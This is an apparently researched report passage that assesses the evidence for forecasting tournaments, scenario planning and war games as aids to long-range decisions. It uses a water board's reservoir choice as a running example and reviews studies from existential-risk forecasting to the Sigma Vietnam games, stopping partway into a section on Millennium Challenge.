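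The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other. The participants may have understood each other's reasons better by the end, but a board that needed one probability for its planning would still have had to choose between two.

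By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't occur. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

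The forecasters' largest errors were expecting carbon capture and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to advance much faster than they did, and expecting AI to advance much more slowly. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. The four results are closely related, so they are closer to one surprise about the speed of AI progress than to four separate tests of the two groups.

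The quarter of participants who were most accurate on short-range questions didn't consistently give higher or lower chances of long-range catastrophe than the least accurate quarter. A decision maker therefore can't yet settle the argument about long-range risk by listening to whoever has the better short-range record. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, and those results could be more informative.

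*Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Tetlock and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller project that tried to find out why people disagreed about AI. For eight weeks, 22 people took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on research that both sides accept as fair. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the other at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, but the two groups remained far apart.

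Stubbornness isn't the only possible explanation. Suppose both groups agree that some event would be ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If the event happens, the worried group should raise its estimate of catastrophe from 20 to about 71 per cent, and the sceptical group from 0.12 to about 1.2 per cent. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to 70, even though both responded correctly. If the event were instead ten times as likely in the safe world, the worried group should lower its estimate to about 2.4 per cent, which would nearly close the gap. How much people can learn from new evidence depends on what that evidence is, and they can't get it by discussing the question beforehand.

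### From a forecast to a decision

Tournaments measure how accurate people's forecasts are. None of the studies above measured whether an organisation changed its strategy because of a forecast, or whether it did better as a result.

A more accurate probability often does not change the decision. In the earlier example, the water board should build the reservoir if the chance of growing demand is above about 56 per cent, and the pipeline if it is below. If demand does grow, a team that had raised its estimate from 60 to 90 per cent cuts its Brier score from 0.32 to 0.02, but the board builds the same reservoir. Correcting the estimate from 60 to 50 per cent is a much smaller change, but it leads the board to switch to the pipeline and gain 10 points on average. Extra forecasting effort is therefore most useful when the estimate is close to the point where the decision would change.

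Decision makers also need to know what would happen under each option. Some tournament questions came close to this. In one, forecasters estimated whether North Korea would conduct another nuclear test if a United Nations committee extended its list of sanctioned people and organisations, and whether it would if the committee did not. Only one of these conditions can occur, so researchers can never score the forecast for the other. The committee might also extend the list because it expected a test, so even an accurate forecast might not show what effect the sanctions would have.

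Governments have shown some interest in tournaments. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes one in Britain, in which civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics make anonymous forecasts on world politics. It is meant to improve intelligence analysis, especially on longer-range matters that officials neglect during a crisis. The participation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the forecasts changed ministers' decisions. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues hoped in 2014 that tournaments would also make polarised policy debates more reasonable. The existential-risk tournament gives little support to that hope, since hardly anyone changed their mind after four months of argument.

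In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to connect forecasts to strategy. An organisation would first describe several contrasting futures, as scenario planners do. It would then write short-range questions whose answers would indicate which future was becoming more likely, and have skilled forecasters answer them. The scenarios would keep the forecasts relevant to the strategy, and planners would get early, measurable signs of change.

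The water board could describe one future in which new housing drives up demand and another in which factories close and demand falls. It could then ask whether the region will approve more than 5,000 homes next year. Suppose the board thinks this has a 60 per cent chance in the first future and a 40 per cent chance in the second. If the region approves fewer, the board should lower its estimate of the chance that demand will grow from 60 to 50 per cent, which is enough to favour the pipeline. If the region approves more, the board should raise the estimate to 69 per cent and still build the reservoir. A board that had reserved the site could wait for the answers to several such questions before choosing what to build.

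The figures of 60 and 40 per cent are the weak point. Forecasters can learn within a year whether they were right about the number of homes, but the link between next year's homes and water use forty years later is another long-range judgement. If the board gets that link wrong, better answers to the short-range questions could make it more confident in the wrong scheme.

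## Experiments and field studies on scenario planning

In scenario planning, the water board takes several contrasting futures seriously and checks how each of its options would do in all of them, instead of planning around the single probability that a forecast gives. Government agencies in the United States and France took up the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the late 1960s. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning by 1981.

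### The steps of a scenario project

Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues used a popular version of scenario planning in four organisations for *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (2019). They first interviewed about six people in each organisation on the problems it faced. In workshops, participants then discussed one important strategic issue, ranked the forces that could affect it by impact and by uncertainty, and chose two that scored high on both. Combining two possible outcomes for each force gave four futures, which the researchers wrote up as stories. Participants commented on whether each story was plausible, challenging and relevant, then scored the organisation's strategies from 1 to 10 for their risks and benefits in each future.

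The water utility might choose demand and rainfall as its two uncertain forces. Its team could then score three options, as in this invented example, where 10 is best:

| Option | Demand grows, same rainfall | Demand grows, less rain | Demand falls, same rainfall | Demand falls, less rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reservoir | 9 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Pipeline | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Pipeline, with the reservoir site reserved | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

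The third option is robust, meaning it does reasonably well in every future. The reservoir does much better if demand grows and much worse if it falls.

The team should also list early signs that one future is becoming more likely, such as a run of dry winters, and keep watching for them. But Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, a review of 137 articles, point out that most of the literature treats scenario planning as a single exercise. The short-range forecasting questions that Scoblic and Tetlock proposed would be one way to continue the work after the workshops.

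Scenario planning depends on scenarios that differ enough to test an organization's options, and planners often fail to produce them. Balarezo and Nielsen cite a comparison of 13 sets of scenarios about the future of Russia, nearly all of which included a best case, a worst case, a continuation of current conditions and some regional variation. In another review, only half of 22 scenario studies included a sharp break with existing trends. A team that spends months on four similar scenarios will learn little about which of its options are robust.

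### How long it takes

Scenario projects can last from a day to a year or more. Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinose (2019), in *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested*, surveyed people who had taken a scenario planning course at a European business school and analysed 128 of their projects. At least half of the projects lasted more than a month. The typical respondent spent 20 to 40 per cent of their working time on a project while it was running. Most respondents led their projects, so ordinary participants probably spent less. If five people at the utility each gave 30 per cent of their time for three months, the project would use four and a half months of one person's work.

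Ramirez and colleagues conclude that scenario planning takes less time than people expect. However, their questionnaire asked how much time respondents had *wanted* to spend. The typical answer was 41 to 60 per cent of their working time. Of the 128 respondents, 62 spent less than they wanted, 61 spent about as much, and 5 spent more. Those who spent less may have been too busy to spend more, which would not show that the work took less time than they expected.

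The researchers also conclude that experience makes the work quicker, but most of their data suggest the opposite. People who had taken part in more projects spent a larger share of their time on the one they described (a correlation of 0.26), as did people in organisations that did more scenario planning (0.22). Respondents with more years of practice since the course spent a smaller share once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Scenario planning may be a bigger part of experienced people's jobs, in which case the survey is weak evidence of how quickly they work.

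The survey also can't show whether longer projects give better results. Most research on the effects of scenario planning can't either, because it compares people with and without scenarios, or the same people before and after a workshop.

### Confidence and other beliefs

The two best-known experiments on whether scenario planning reduces overconfidence reached opposite conclusions. Advocates expect it to, because people who have imagined several futures should be less sure of any one of them. Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked business students to estimate quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, with a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades.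 Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about the topics they were estimating. The measures also differed, because a person can give a wide range and still feel sure of the number in the middle. Neither result shows whether scenarios made anyone more accurate. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow, and nobody can fully score a fifty-year forecast from the 1990s until the 2040s.

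Scenarios could increase confidence because a detailed story is easy to believe. If a story contains five independent developments, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all five happen is 17 per cent. People often judge such a combination to be more likely than one of its parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use this mistake to get people to take neglected futures seriously. It can also mislead them. Balarezo and Nielsen describe a study by Sedor (2002) in which financial analysts made more optimistic forecasts when a company's managers followed disappointing results with a scenario-like account of the future.

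Phadnis and colleagues tested experienced people instead of students, in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies and a port. Each host wanted advice on what to build or fund for the next 30 years, a decision much like the water board's. The participants included owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. They gave their recommendations before seeing any scenarios and again after discussing several. In two of the workshops, they also said how confident they were each time.

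At the port, participants changed 69 per cent of their judgements. Some became surer and others less sure, so average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certainty. The workshops had no control group, and people often answer slightly differently when asked the same questions again, so the scenarios probably didn't cause all of these changes.

The researchers assigned each participant one scenario, largely at random, to study before seeing the rest. Participants who changed their minds tended to move towards projects that suited their scenario. When a group had voted a project useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent for all projects. This comparison is partly circular, because the same people voted on which projects were useful. Still, it gives the water board a good reason not to study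 only one vivid future, which could influence members however unlikely it is.

Chermack and colleagues asked 42 people in four organisations to rate their organisation's agility, or ability to notice and respond to change, at the start and end of scenario projects lasting about four months. None of the four average ratings moved by more than about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 6. The sample was small, but the intervals around these figures rule out average changes much larger than a third of a point. The second survey took place at the last workshop, before participants had much chance to use what they had learned. Ratings could also stay the same in an organisation that had become more agile if its staff had learned how much faster they needed to be.

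### Choices in the laboratory

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) describes an experiment that compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to explore a large set of options for managing a fishery, then recommended one that would meet several goals despite great uncertainty. The tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to some participants and as forecasts to others. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainties.

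Robust choices are sometimes worse. In the invented table, if the board thinks demand has a 60 per cent chance of growing and both kinds of rainfall are equally likely, it would expect the reservoir to average 6.2 points and the robust option 5.6. If the true chance of growth is only 40 per cent, the reservoir averages 4.8 and the robust option 5.4. Scenarios should therefore help most when people trust their forecasts too much, and could make decisions worse when the forecasts are good.

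Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded, for example as an 80 per cent chance of success or a 20 per cent chance of failure. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, so this result is less convincing than the reduction in bias.

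A smaller study that also relied on self-ratings found weaker evidence of a benefit. Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, asked 11 employees of a manufacturer and 36 engineering students to choose between two product concepts within ten minutes. Some participants received a description of two possible futures for each concept. They rated their decision process higher than the others did on six of seven practices, such as having clear criteria, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On three of the six, the scenario group's ratings had not improved, and the groups differed only because the other group's ratings fell. The study also tested a very weak version of scenario planning, because participants spent ten minutes with ready-made scenarios instead of building and arguing about the futures themselves,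 as the method is supposed to have them do.

In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) examined whether scenarios help people give up a strategy that has stopped working. Participants played a business game over several rounds and had to change strategy partway through to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy. This is discouraging for successful companies, which may have the most trouble noticing that conditions have changed.

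The game always rewarded players for switching, so it can't show whether scenarios help people tell when they should switch. Any exercise that made players more inclined to switch would also have improved their results. In a real company the old strategy may still be the right one, and abandoning it could be expensive. MacKay (2012) raises a related worry in *Scenario planning strategic practice and top management*, that scenario planning might make leaders too far-sighted, but the case described there does not establish this.

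### Choices in real organisations

The third workshop that Phadnis and colleagues ran, at a federal transport agency, comes closer to a real decision. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 participants chose among four investment options. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and decide on projects later. After the workshop, the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share for the two most flexible options rose from 20 to 34 per cent.

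This shift may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The statistical test treated 351 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people. The questionnaire told participants how flexible each choice was, and the workshop encouraged them to look for investments that would be useful in most futures, so some may have given the answer that seemed to be expected. Participants were also advising the agency and would not be accountable for the result. For the water board, a similar shift might mean reserving the reservoir site instead of starting to build, which would be an improvement only if keeping the option open was worth the cost.

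Published case studies follow organisations for longer, but they are a biased sample. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* argues that the literature is full of apparent success stories that reveal little about when the method works or why. In *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team* (2002), Hodgkinson and Wright usefully describe a project of their own that failed.

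In *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008) describe their work with nine senior managers at a large company they called Beta Co. In interviews before the workshops, one manager thought the company would be gone in ten years if it carried on as it was. Others saw no great hurry, or thought the board of directors should decide. The managers were also afraid to enter new markets, where the company had little experience. The scenarios then made it clear that new technology would eventually replace the company's main product. None of the alternative strategies the managers came up with worked across the different futures, so the company continued as before.

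Wright and colleagues explain this failure with a psychological theory by Irving Janis and Leon Mann. When people believe that both changing and not changing are dangerous, and see no better option, they cope by delaying, passing the decision to someone else or exaggerating the strengths of the current plan. The scenarios made the danger more vivid without giving the managers a better option. A simpler explanation is that the company needed a better option more than a clearer picture of the threat. A team in this position might do better to spend its time inventing and trying out new products.

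In the same article, Wright and colleagues compare Beta Co with ABC Co, a Scottish whisky bottler whose managers initially wanted to increase production by 25 per cent. In the workshops, the managers realised that they were carrying much of their customers' and suppliers' risk, because they accepted orders at short notice and paid to store large stocks of bottles and labels. They proposed that ABC manage the supply chain for its whole parent group, and about 18 months later a director confirmed that it had taken on this role. However, Wright and colleagues chose their explanation knowing how both projects had ended. They count ABC's project as a success because it changed the strategy, but they do not show that the new strategy made more money.

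A decision can also change long after a workshop seems to have failed. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) introduces a special issue of *California Management Review* that includes Steven González and Loizos Heracleous's study of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. A planning team described three futures, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a 2006 retreat they rejected the scenarios and wrote more familiar ones. Over the following years, though, the centre formed partnerships with industry and adopted much of the rejected idea.

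A survey at the end of the retreat would have missed this change. But commercial spaceflight also grew a great deal in those years, so the centre might have looked for partners even without the scenarios. The study draws on the experience of a researcher who spent more than three decades inside NASA, which gives it unusual detail but can't show what the centre would have done otherwise.

Another article in the issue suggests that organisations can do scenario planning without it affecting their decisions. Belinda Wade and colleagues read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that had used scenarios to examine climate risk. Many seemed to treat the exercise as "box-ticking". Most gave few details about their assumptions or how the scenarios had informed their strategy, and only some described specific changes to investments, business models or risk management. Public reports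 may leave out confidential decisions, so the companies could have used their scenarios more than they disclosed. Still, a survey that counted all 24 as scenario planners would combine very different practices.

### Company performance

Very few studies examine how scenario planning affects an organisation's results. Balarezo and Nielsen found only two in their review. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) studied firms in two British industries and found that scenario planning was associated with faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital. Balarezo and Nielsen consider this only mild support, because the sample was small, the study did not control for important differences between firms, and some non-financial results were worse among firms that used scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues add that causation may run the other way, since strong firms may be more likely to adopt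 the method. In the other study, Visser and Chermack (2009) interviewed senior managers at nine companies. The managers reported some benefit, but they were not neutral judges because they had paid for the scenario projects.

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) studied corporate foresight, a broader term for the ways companies look for and respond to long-term change. They rated firms' foresight, then compared the firms' performance several years later. The better-prepared firms were doing better. Rating foresight first reduces the risk of reverse causation but doesn't remove the selection effect, since firms with better foresight may also have been better run in other ways.

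The table groups the research by what it measured. Some studies appear at more than one level.

| Level of outcome | Studies | Strongest design |
|---|---|---|
| What people felt | Chermack and colleagues on agility; Parolin and colleagues; self-ratings in Meissner and Wulf | Experiment with a comparison group |
| What they believed | Schoemaker; Kuhn and Sniezek; Sedor; Phadnis and colleagues on confidence; Healey and Hodgkinson on belief in a new strategy | Experiment with a comparison group |
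| What they decided | *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*; Meissner and Wulf on framing; Healey and Hodgkinson; Phadnis and colleagues on flexibility; the Beta Co, ABC Co, NASA and Australian cases | Experiment with a comparison group |
| What happened afterwards | Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis; Visser and Chermack; Rohrbeck and Kum | Comparison of firms that chose their own practices |

The players in Healey and Hodgkinson's study got results only in a game whose rules the researchers had written. None of the studies that measured real company performance assigned scenario planning at random. The experiments give some reason to think scenarios can change decisions, especially towards more robust or flexible options, but whether those decisions lead to better results is largely unknown.

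The special issue's editors are more confident than this evidence justifies. They say the method has "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decision-making, and several of them are leading researchers and teachers of it. They also acknowledge that the field lacks objective standards for judging scenarios, and they call for better measures of the method's effects. The book chapter *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* proposes learning from medical research, which has dealt with similar problems in working out whether a treatment causes a recovery.

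### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Much of scenario planning's reputation comes from Shell. In the early 1970s, planners including Pierre Wack and Ted Newland presented the company's managers with several futures for the oil market. In one of them, the producing countries held back supply and the price rose sharply. Prices jumped in 1973, and Shell is famous for responding faster and more successfully than its competitors.

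Balarezo and Nielsen report that Shell's early scenarios repeatedly failed to affect what the company did. Wack then adapted the scenarios to the concerns of particular managers, and the company asked those managers how they would act in each one. If the usual account is right, the planning changed what managers believed, then what they decided, and finally how well the company did.

That account comes largely from Wack, who published two articles about the work in 1985, and from other former Shell planners. They knew the details better than anyone, but they were describing their own success. Shell was a rich company with many skilled analysts, and it might have adapted well to the shock without scenarios. Its competitors differed from it in too many ways to show how it would have done without them.

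People also remember Shell because one of its scenarios came close to what happened. If 50 companies each write a set of scenarios, and each set has a 10 per cent chance of including the next great shock, about five companies will look far-sighted, and writers will study those. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives a similar example from the delivery company UPS, where a scenario about a deregulated global market led managers to invest in retail shops. The article treats the story as an anecdote and says there is almost no experimental evidence on executives' judgement.

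Even if Shell's planners deserve most of the credit for its success, the water board could not infer from it what a few workshops would achieve. Shell spent years on the method and put a great deal of money, staff and data into it. The experiments mostly tested a single exercise lasting a day or less, so they may have missed benefits that appear only after managers have used scenarios several times. Shell's experience fits that possibility and Dror's idea that planning achieves little until it passes some threshold. To find out, researchers would need to assign some organisations to a single workshop and others to several years of repeated work, and follow the results of both.

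## War games and crisis exercises

In a war game, other people can react to the plan, which they can't do in scenario planning because the planners write the futures in advance. Suppose the water board prefers the pipeline because a neighbouring region has agreed to sell it water. One team plays the board and another plays the neighbour. When the umpires announce a drought, the second team may keep the water for its own voters. A planner could think of this alone, but one who wants the pipeline to work has little reason to look for ways it could fail.

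The game designer Peter Perla defines a war game as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. Bae (2022) adopts this definition in *Forging Wargamers*, a collection of essays on training people to design and use such games. In a common type, the seminar game, each team reads about a situation and decides what to do. Umpires work out the results of these decisions, add events of their own and describe the new situation, which completes one move. Some umpires follow written rules, while others rely on their own judgement, which is called free adjudication. After the last move, everyone discusses what they did and why. In military games, Blue is usually the sponsor's side and Red is the opponent.

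Games can also show that an opponent doesn't act as one person. National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002) describes a large American exercise that year in which the officer playing a Red commander hid many of his plans from the former ambassador playing Red's leader. The officer learned afterwards that the leader had been hiding his real intentions too. An analyst who treats Red as a single actor could easily miss such divisions.

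### Predicting a conflict by acting it out

The best comparative evidence comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who tested whether acting out a conflict helps people predict how it will end. They used real disputes that were obscure or disguised. In one, from 1975, Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq, and both armies were gathering at the border. Participants chose whether Iraq was most likely to declare war, Iraq was most likely to bomb the dam, or Syria was most likely to release more water, which is what happened.

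In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) compared three ways of forecasting. Some participants used only their judgement. Others played the parties to the dispute, met and negotiated, and the researchers counted the group's decision as its forecast. Game theorists, who study mathematically how rivals should act, also made forecasts. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) gave the same eight conflicts to specialists in fields such as industrial relations. In *Role thinking* (2011), they asked people to imagine themselves as each party without acting out the roles.

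| How people made the forecast | Forecasts | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28 |
| Students using their judgement | 354 | 31 |
| Specialists using their judgement | 106 | 32 |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31 |
| Students thinking about each party's role | 107 | 33 |
| Naval postgraduates thinking about each party's role | 101 | 31 |
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62 |

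The role-thinking study used nine conflicts instead of eight, and students who acted them out were right 60 per cent of the time. These results would surprise most people. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how often each group would be right, the median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for students acting out the conflict.

Spending longer on a forecast did not help much. Game theorists who spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast were right 34 per cent of the time, and those who took longer were right 30 per cent of the time. They chose how long to spend, so this doesn't show that thinking for longer made them less accurate. Experience didn't help either. Specialists with under five years in conflict management were right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those with more.

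Green and Armstrong also asked some students to imagine 100 similar conflicts and estimate how many would end in each way. Their forecasts were no better than those of students who just picked the ending they thought most likely. Training people to start from base rates did improve accuracy in forecasting tournaments, but those forecasters could look up how often similar events had happened, while these students had to invent the frequencies. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports 45 per cent accuracy for forecasters who used structured analogies, a method based on real conflicts similar to the one being forecast.

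Acting out a conflict takes more effort than making a single forecast because it involves several people. Green's pre-test of one dispute, for example, needed 50 students for ten simulations. But spending the same effort on more individual forecasts would probably not have worked as well. When Green took the most common forecast for each conflict, the game theorists got three of the eight right and the role-players got seven. Asking more people helps little if most of them make the same mistake. In a dispute over public support for Dutch artists, only 5 per cent of students using their judgement chose the actual ending, fewer than the 17 per cent expected from random choice.

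Green and Armstrong think conflicts involve too many actions and reactions for one person to think through. Someone who only imagines the other side's view still has to guess how it will respond to each offer, whereas in a simulation another person responds.

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen about once in 256 times if each group were equally likely to do better. Eight is a small sample, and Green could not show that the conflicts were typical. He wrote most of the lists of possible endings after the disputes were over, whereas a real negotiator has no list that is sure to include the actual ending. The game theorists also don't seem to have built formal models. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that biases in the first round of experiments actually favoured the game theorists. But he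 was Green's collaborator, and a replication by someone else would be more convincing.

These experiments are good evidence that the method used to predict what other people will do can matter more than the hours spent on it. But they tested forecasts of disputes that were close to a decision, not whether anyone chose a better strategy for the next twenty years.

### What players learn

The US Naval War College, which teaches mid-career and senior officers, has tested whether war games help its students learn. Instructors on two standard courses chose whether their classes would play a game based on the 1944 Battle of Leyte Gulf. The researchers tested students before the topic began and again after they studied the battle as a case study. Students who then played the game took a third test. The results suggested that playing the game increased learning, according to both objective measures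 and the students' own ratings.

However, instructors who chose the game may have been more enthusiastic teachers. The players also spent extra time on a battle they had just studied, and another few hours of reading or discussion might have helped as much. Even so, this is much better evidence than the college had before. In a 2019 survey, over 95 per cent of students who had played a war game agreed that it was valuable. The college used that result in deciding to run more games, although it had no objective measure of what those students had learned.

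People who work on war games admit that they have not convinced everyone that the games are valuable. Bae describes a US Office of Naval Intelligence programme that used games to teach junior analysts. The office ended it in 2011 and ran a shorter version in 2014. Bae believes games have educational value but concludes that gaming for professional development needs "a more persuasive argument" to survive and grow. In *Promise Unfulfilled*, Bae and Brown describe the Marine Corps's repeated struggles to keep its own gaming programmes going.

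Wong and Heath (2021), in *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?*, complain that much of what the Pentagon calls wargaming isn't wargaming. They consider real games one of the few ways to test ideas about battle. But if officials also call briefings and group discussions war games, counting an organisation's war games is a poor way to measure how often anyone challenged its plans.

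A few researchers have designed games as experiments. *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020) describes SIGNAL, a game about three invented countries, two of which have nuclear weapons. In each round, players first trade, negotiate and show which actions they might take, and then choose whether to take them. They can win without fighting. The researchers can give one set of players a weapon, withhold it from another, and compare how often each goes to war. The seminar games that governments favour are too expensive to repeat in this way, and researchers have to interpret what the players said.

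Researchers need many games to detect a modest effect. Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed 44 board games and had collected about 500 online ones. Suppose half the games included a new weapon, and players used nuclear weapons in 50 per cent of the games without it. With 44 games, researchers would have a good chance of detecting the new weapon's effect only if it raised nuclear use to about 87 per cent. With 500 games, a rise to about 62 per cent would be enough. A government that plays an expensive seminar game once or twice can't estimate the effect.

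Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that players needn't behave exactly like real leaders, because the experiment compares two groups playing the same game. That comparison is enough to show that the weapon changed behaviour in the game, but a real president might respond quite differently, since nobody dies when a player makes a mistake. SIGNAL also wasn't designed to test whether playing it makes anyone a better strategist.

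### Two navies before the Pacific war

The US Navy's games between the world wars are the most famous success in wargaming. Officers at the Naval War College played more than 300 games, and most of the large ones involved a war with Japan. In early versions, the American fleet rushed across the Pacific to save the Philippines and arrived weakened and far from any repair yard. Planners gradually moved towards a slower advance, capturing island bases along the way, which is roughly what the navy did in World War II. PolicyEd, an educational site, calls the games a pivotal part of the navy's success. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said the games had prepared officers for everything except the kamikaze attacks near the end of the war.

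Nimitz gave the games too much credit. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet, and so did Japan's skill with torpedoes at night in 1942. Many of the games also led up to a great battle between battleships that never took place. It is hard to say how much the games contributed, because the navy also tested its ideas in exercises at sea, and American shipyards built far more ships than Japan could. The games probably helped officers understand the problem of distance, because a generation of future commanders worked through it repeatedly over two decades.

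The Japanese navy tested its plans in war games in May 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway. In the usual account, an umpire ruled that American bombers based on Midway had scored nine hits and sunk two Japanese aircraft carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced this to three hits and one sinking, then let the sunken carrier take part in the next stage. In the real battle, the Americans sank all four carriers in the Japanese striking force.

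The claim that Ugaki threw away an accurate warning is doubtful. It comes mainly from two former Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, and historians have found Fuchida unreliable about other parts of the battle. Ugaki's ruling was also reasonable. In the actual battle, bombers based on Midway attacked the carriers repeatedly and didn't hit any of them, so an umpire who knew the outcome might have reduced the nine hits to zero. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage.

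Ugaki reportedly raised a more useful question, which was what the Japanese would do if American carriers appeared while their own aircraft were attacking the island. The fleet's commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, wanted half the strike aircraft kept armed against ships. During the battle, Admiral Chuichi Nagumo ordered crews to rearm those aircraft for another attack on the island. Soon afterwards, a scout plane reported American ships. If this account is right, the planners had noticed the danger and taken a precaution, but Nagumo abandoned it when he had to choose between two urgent tasks.

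### The Sigma games on Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967, the Pentagon ran a series of games called Sigma on the growing war in Vietnam. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that each game took nearly 1,000 hours of work to design and run. In game after game, the Blue team, playing the United States, bombed North Vietnam and failed to make it give up. The first opposing Red team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to be trying not to lose.

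The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) covers an April 1964 game with three teams of about 15 people, two moves and free adjudication. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who worked on Vietnam at the time, recounts the game in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. Some of the Blue team firmly believed that air power would win. By the end, North Vietnam had taken heavy bombing and was still increasing its pressure on the South. Blue could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility.

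General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, angrily claimed that someone had rigged the Sigma game. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, also dismissed the games. But John McCone, the head of the CIA, and George Ball, the under-secretary of state, became less confident that bombing would work. Ball asked his boss why the government was considering air attacks after a game had shown them to be ineffective. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

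The United States began sustained bombing early in 1965. The New York Times, in its summary of the Pentagon's secret history of the war, reported that within months officials judged the bombing militarily ineffective. The United States eventually withdrew, and North Vietnam won in 1975.

The war's poor outcome does not fully answer LeMay's objection. With free adjudication, what bombing achieves in a game depends largely on the umpires' beliefs about it. If umpires in several games share those beliefs, the games will produce similar results whether or not the beliefs are right. Later events support the umpires' view that North Vietnam was willing to keep fighting, but they can't show what a different air campaign would have done, which was part of the dispute between LeMay and his critics.

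The game may also have been unnecessary for seeing the problem. In March 1964, a small group led by Robert Johnson at the State Department spent about two weeks studying whether bombing would work. Using ordinary analysis, it concluded that North Vietnam cared more about controlling the whole country than about protecting its factories, and would respond to escalation with escalation. The game pointed to much the same conclusion a month later. According to Ford, the group's report had no effect on policy either. The main obstacle seems to have been that senior officials were already committed to bombing, which another game or month of analysis would probably not have changed.

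### Millennium Challenge and Hurricane Pam

Millennium Challenge, the 2002 exercise in which the Red commander kept secrets from his own leader, involved about 13,000 troops and took two years to plan. The US Joint Forces Command ran it to test new ways of fighting. Before it began, the general in charge called it "the key to military transformation", so he had a lot to lose if Blue did badly.

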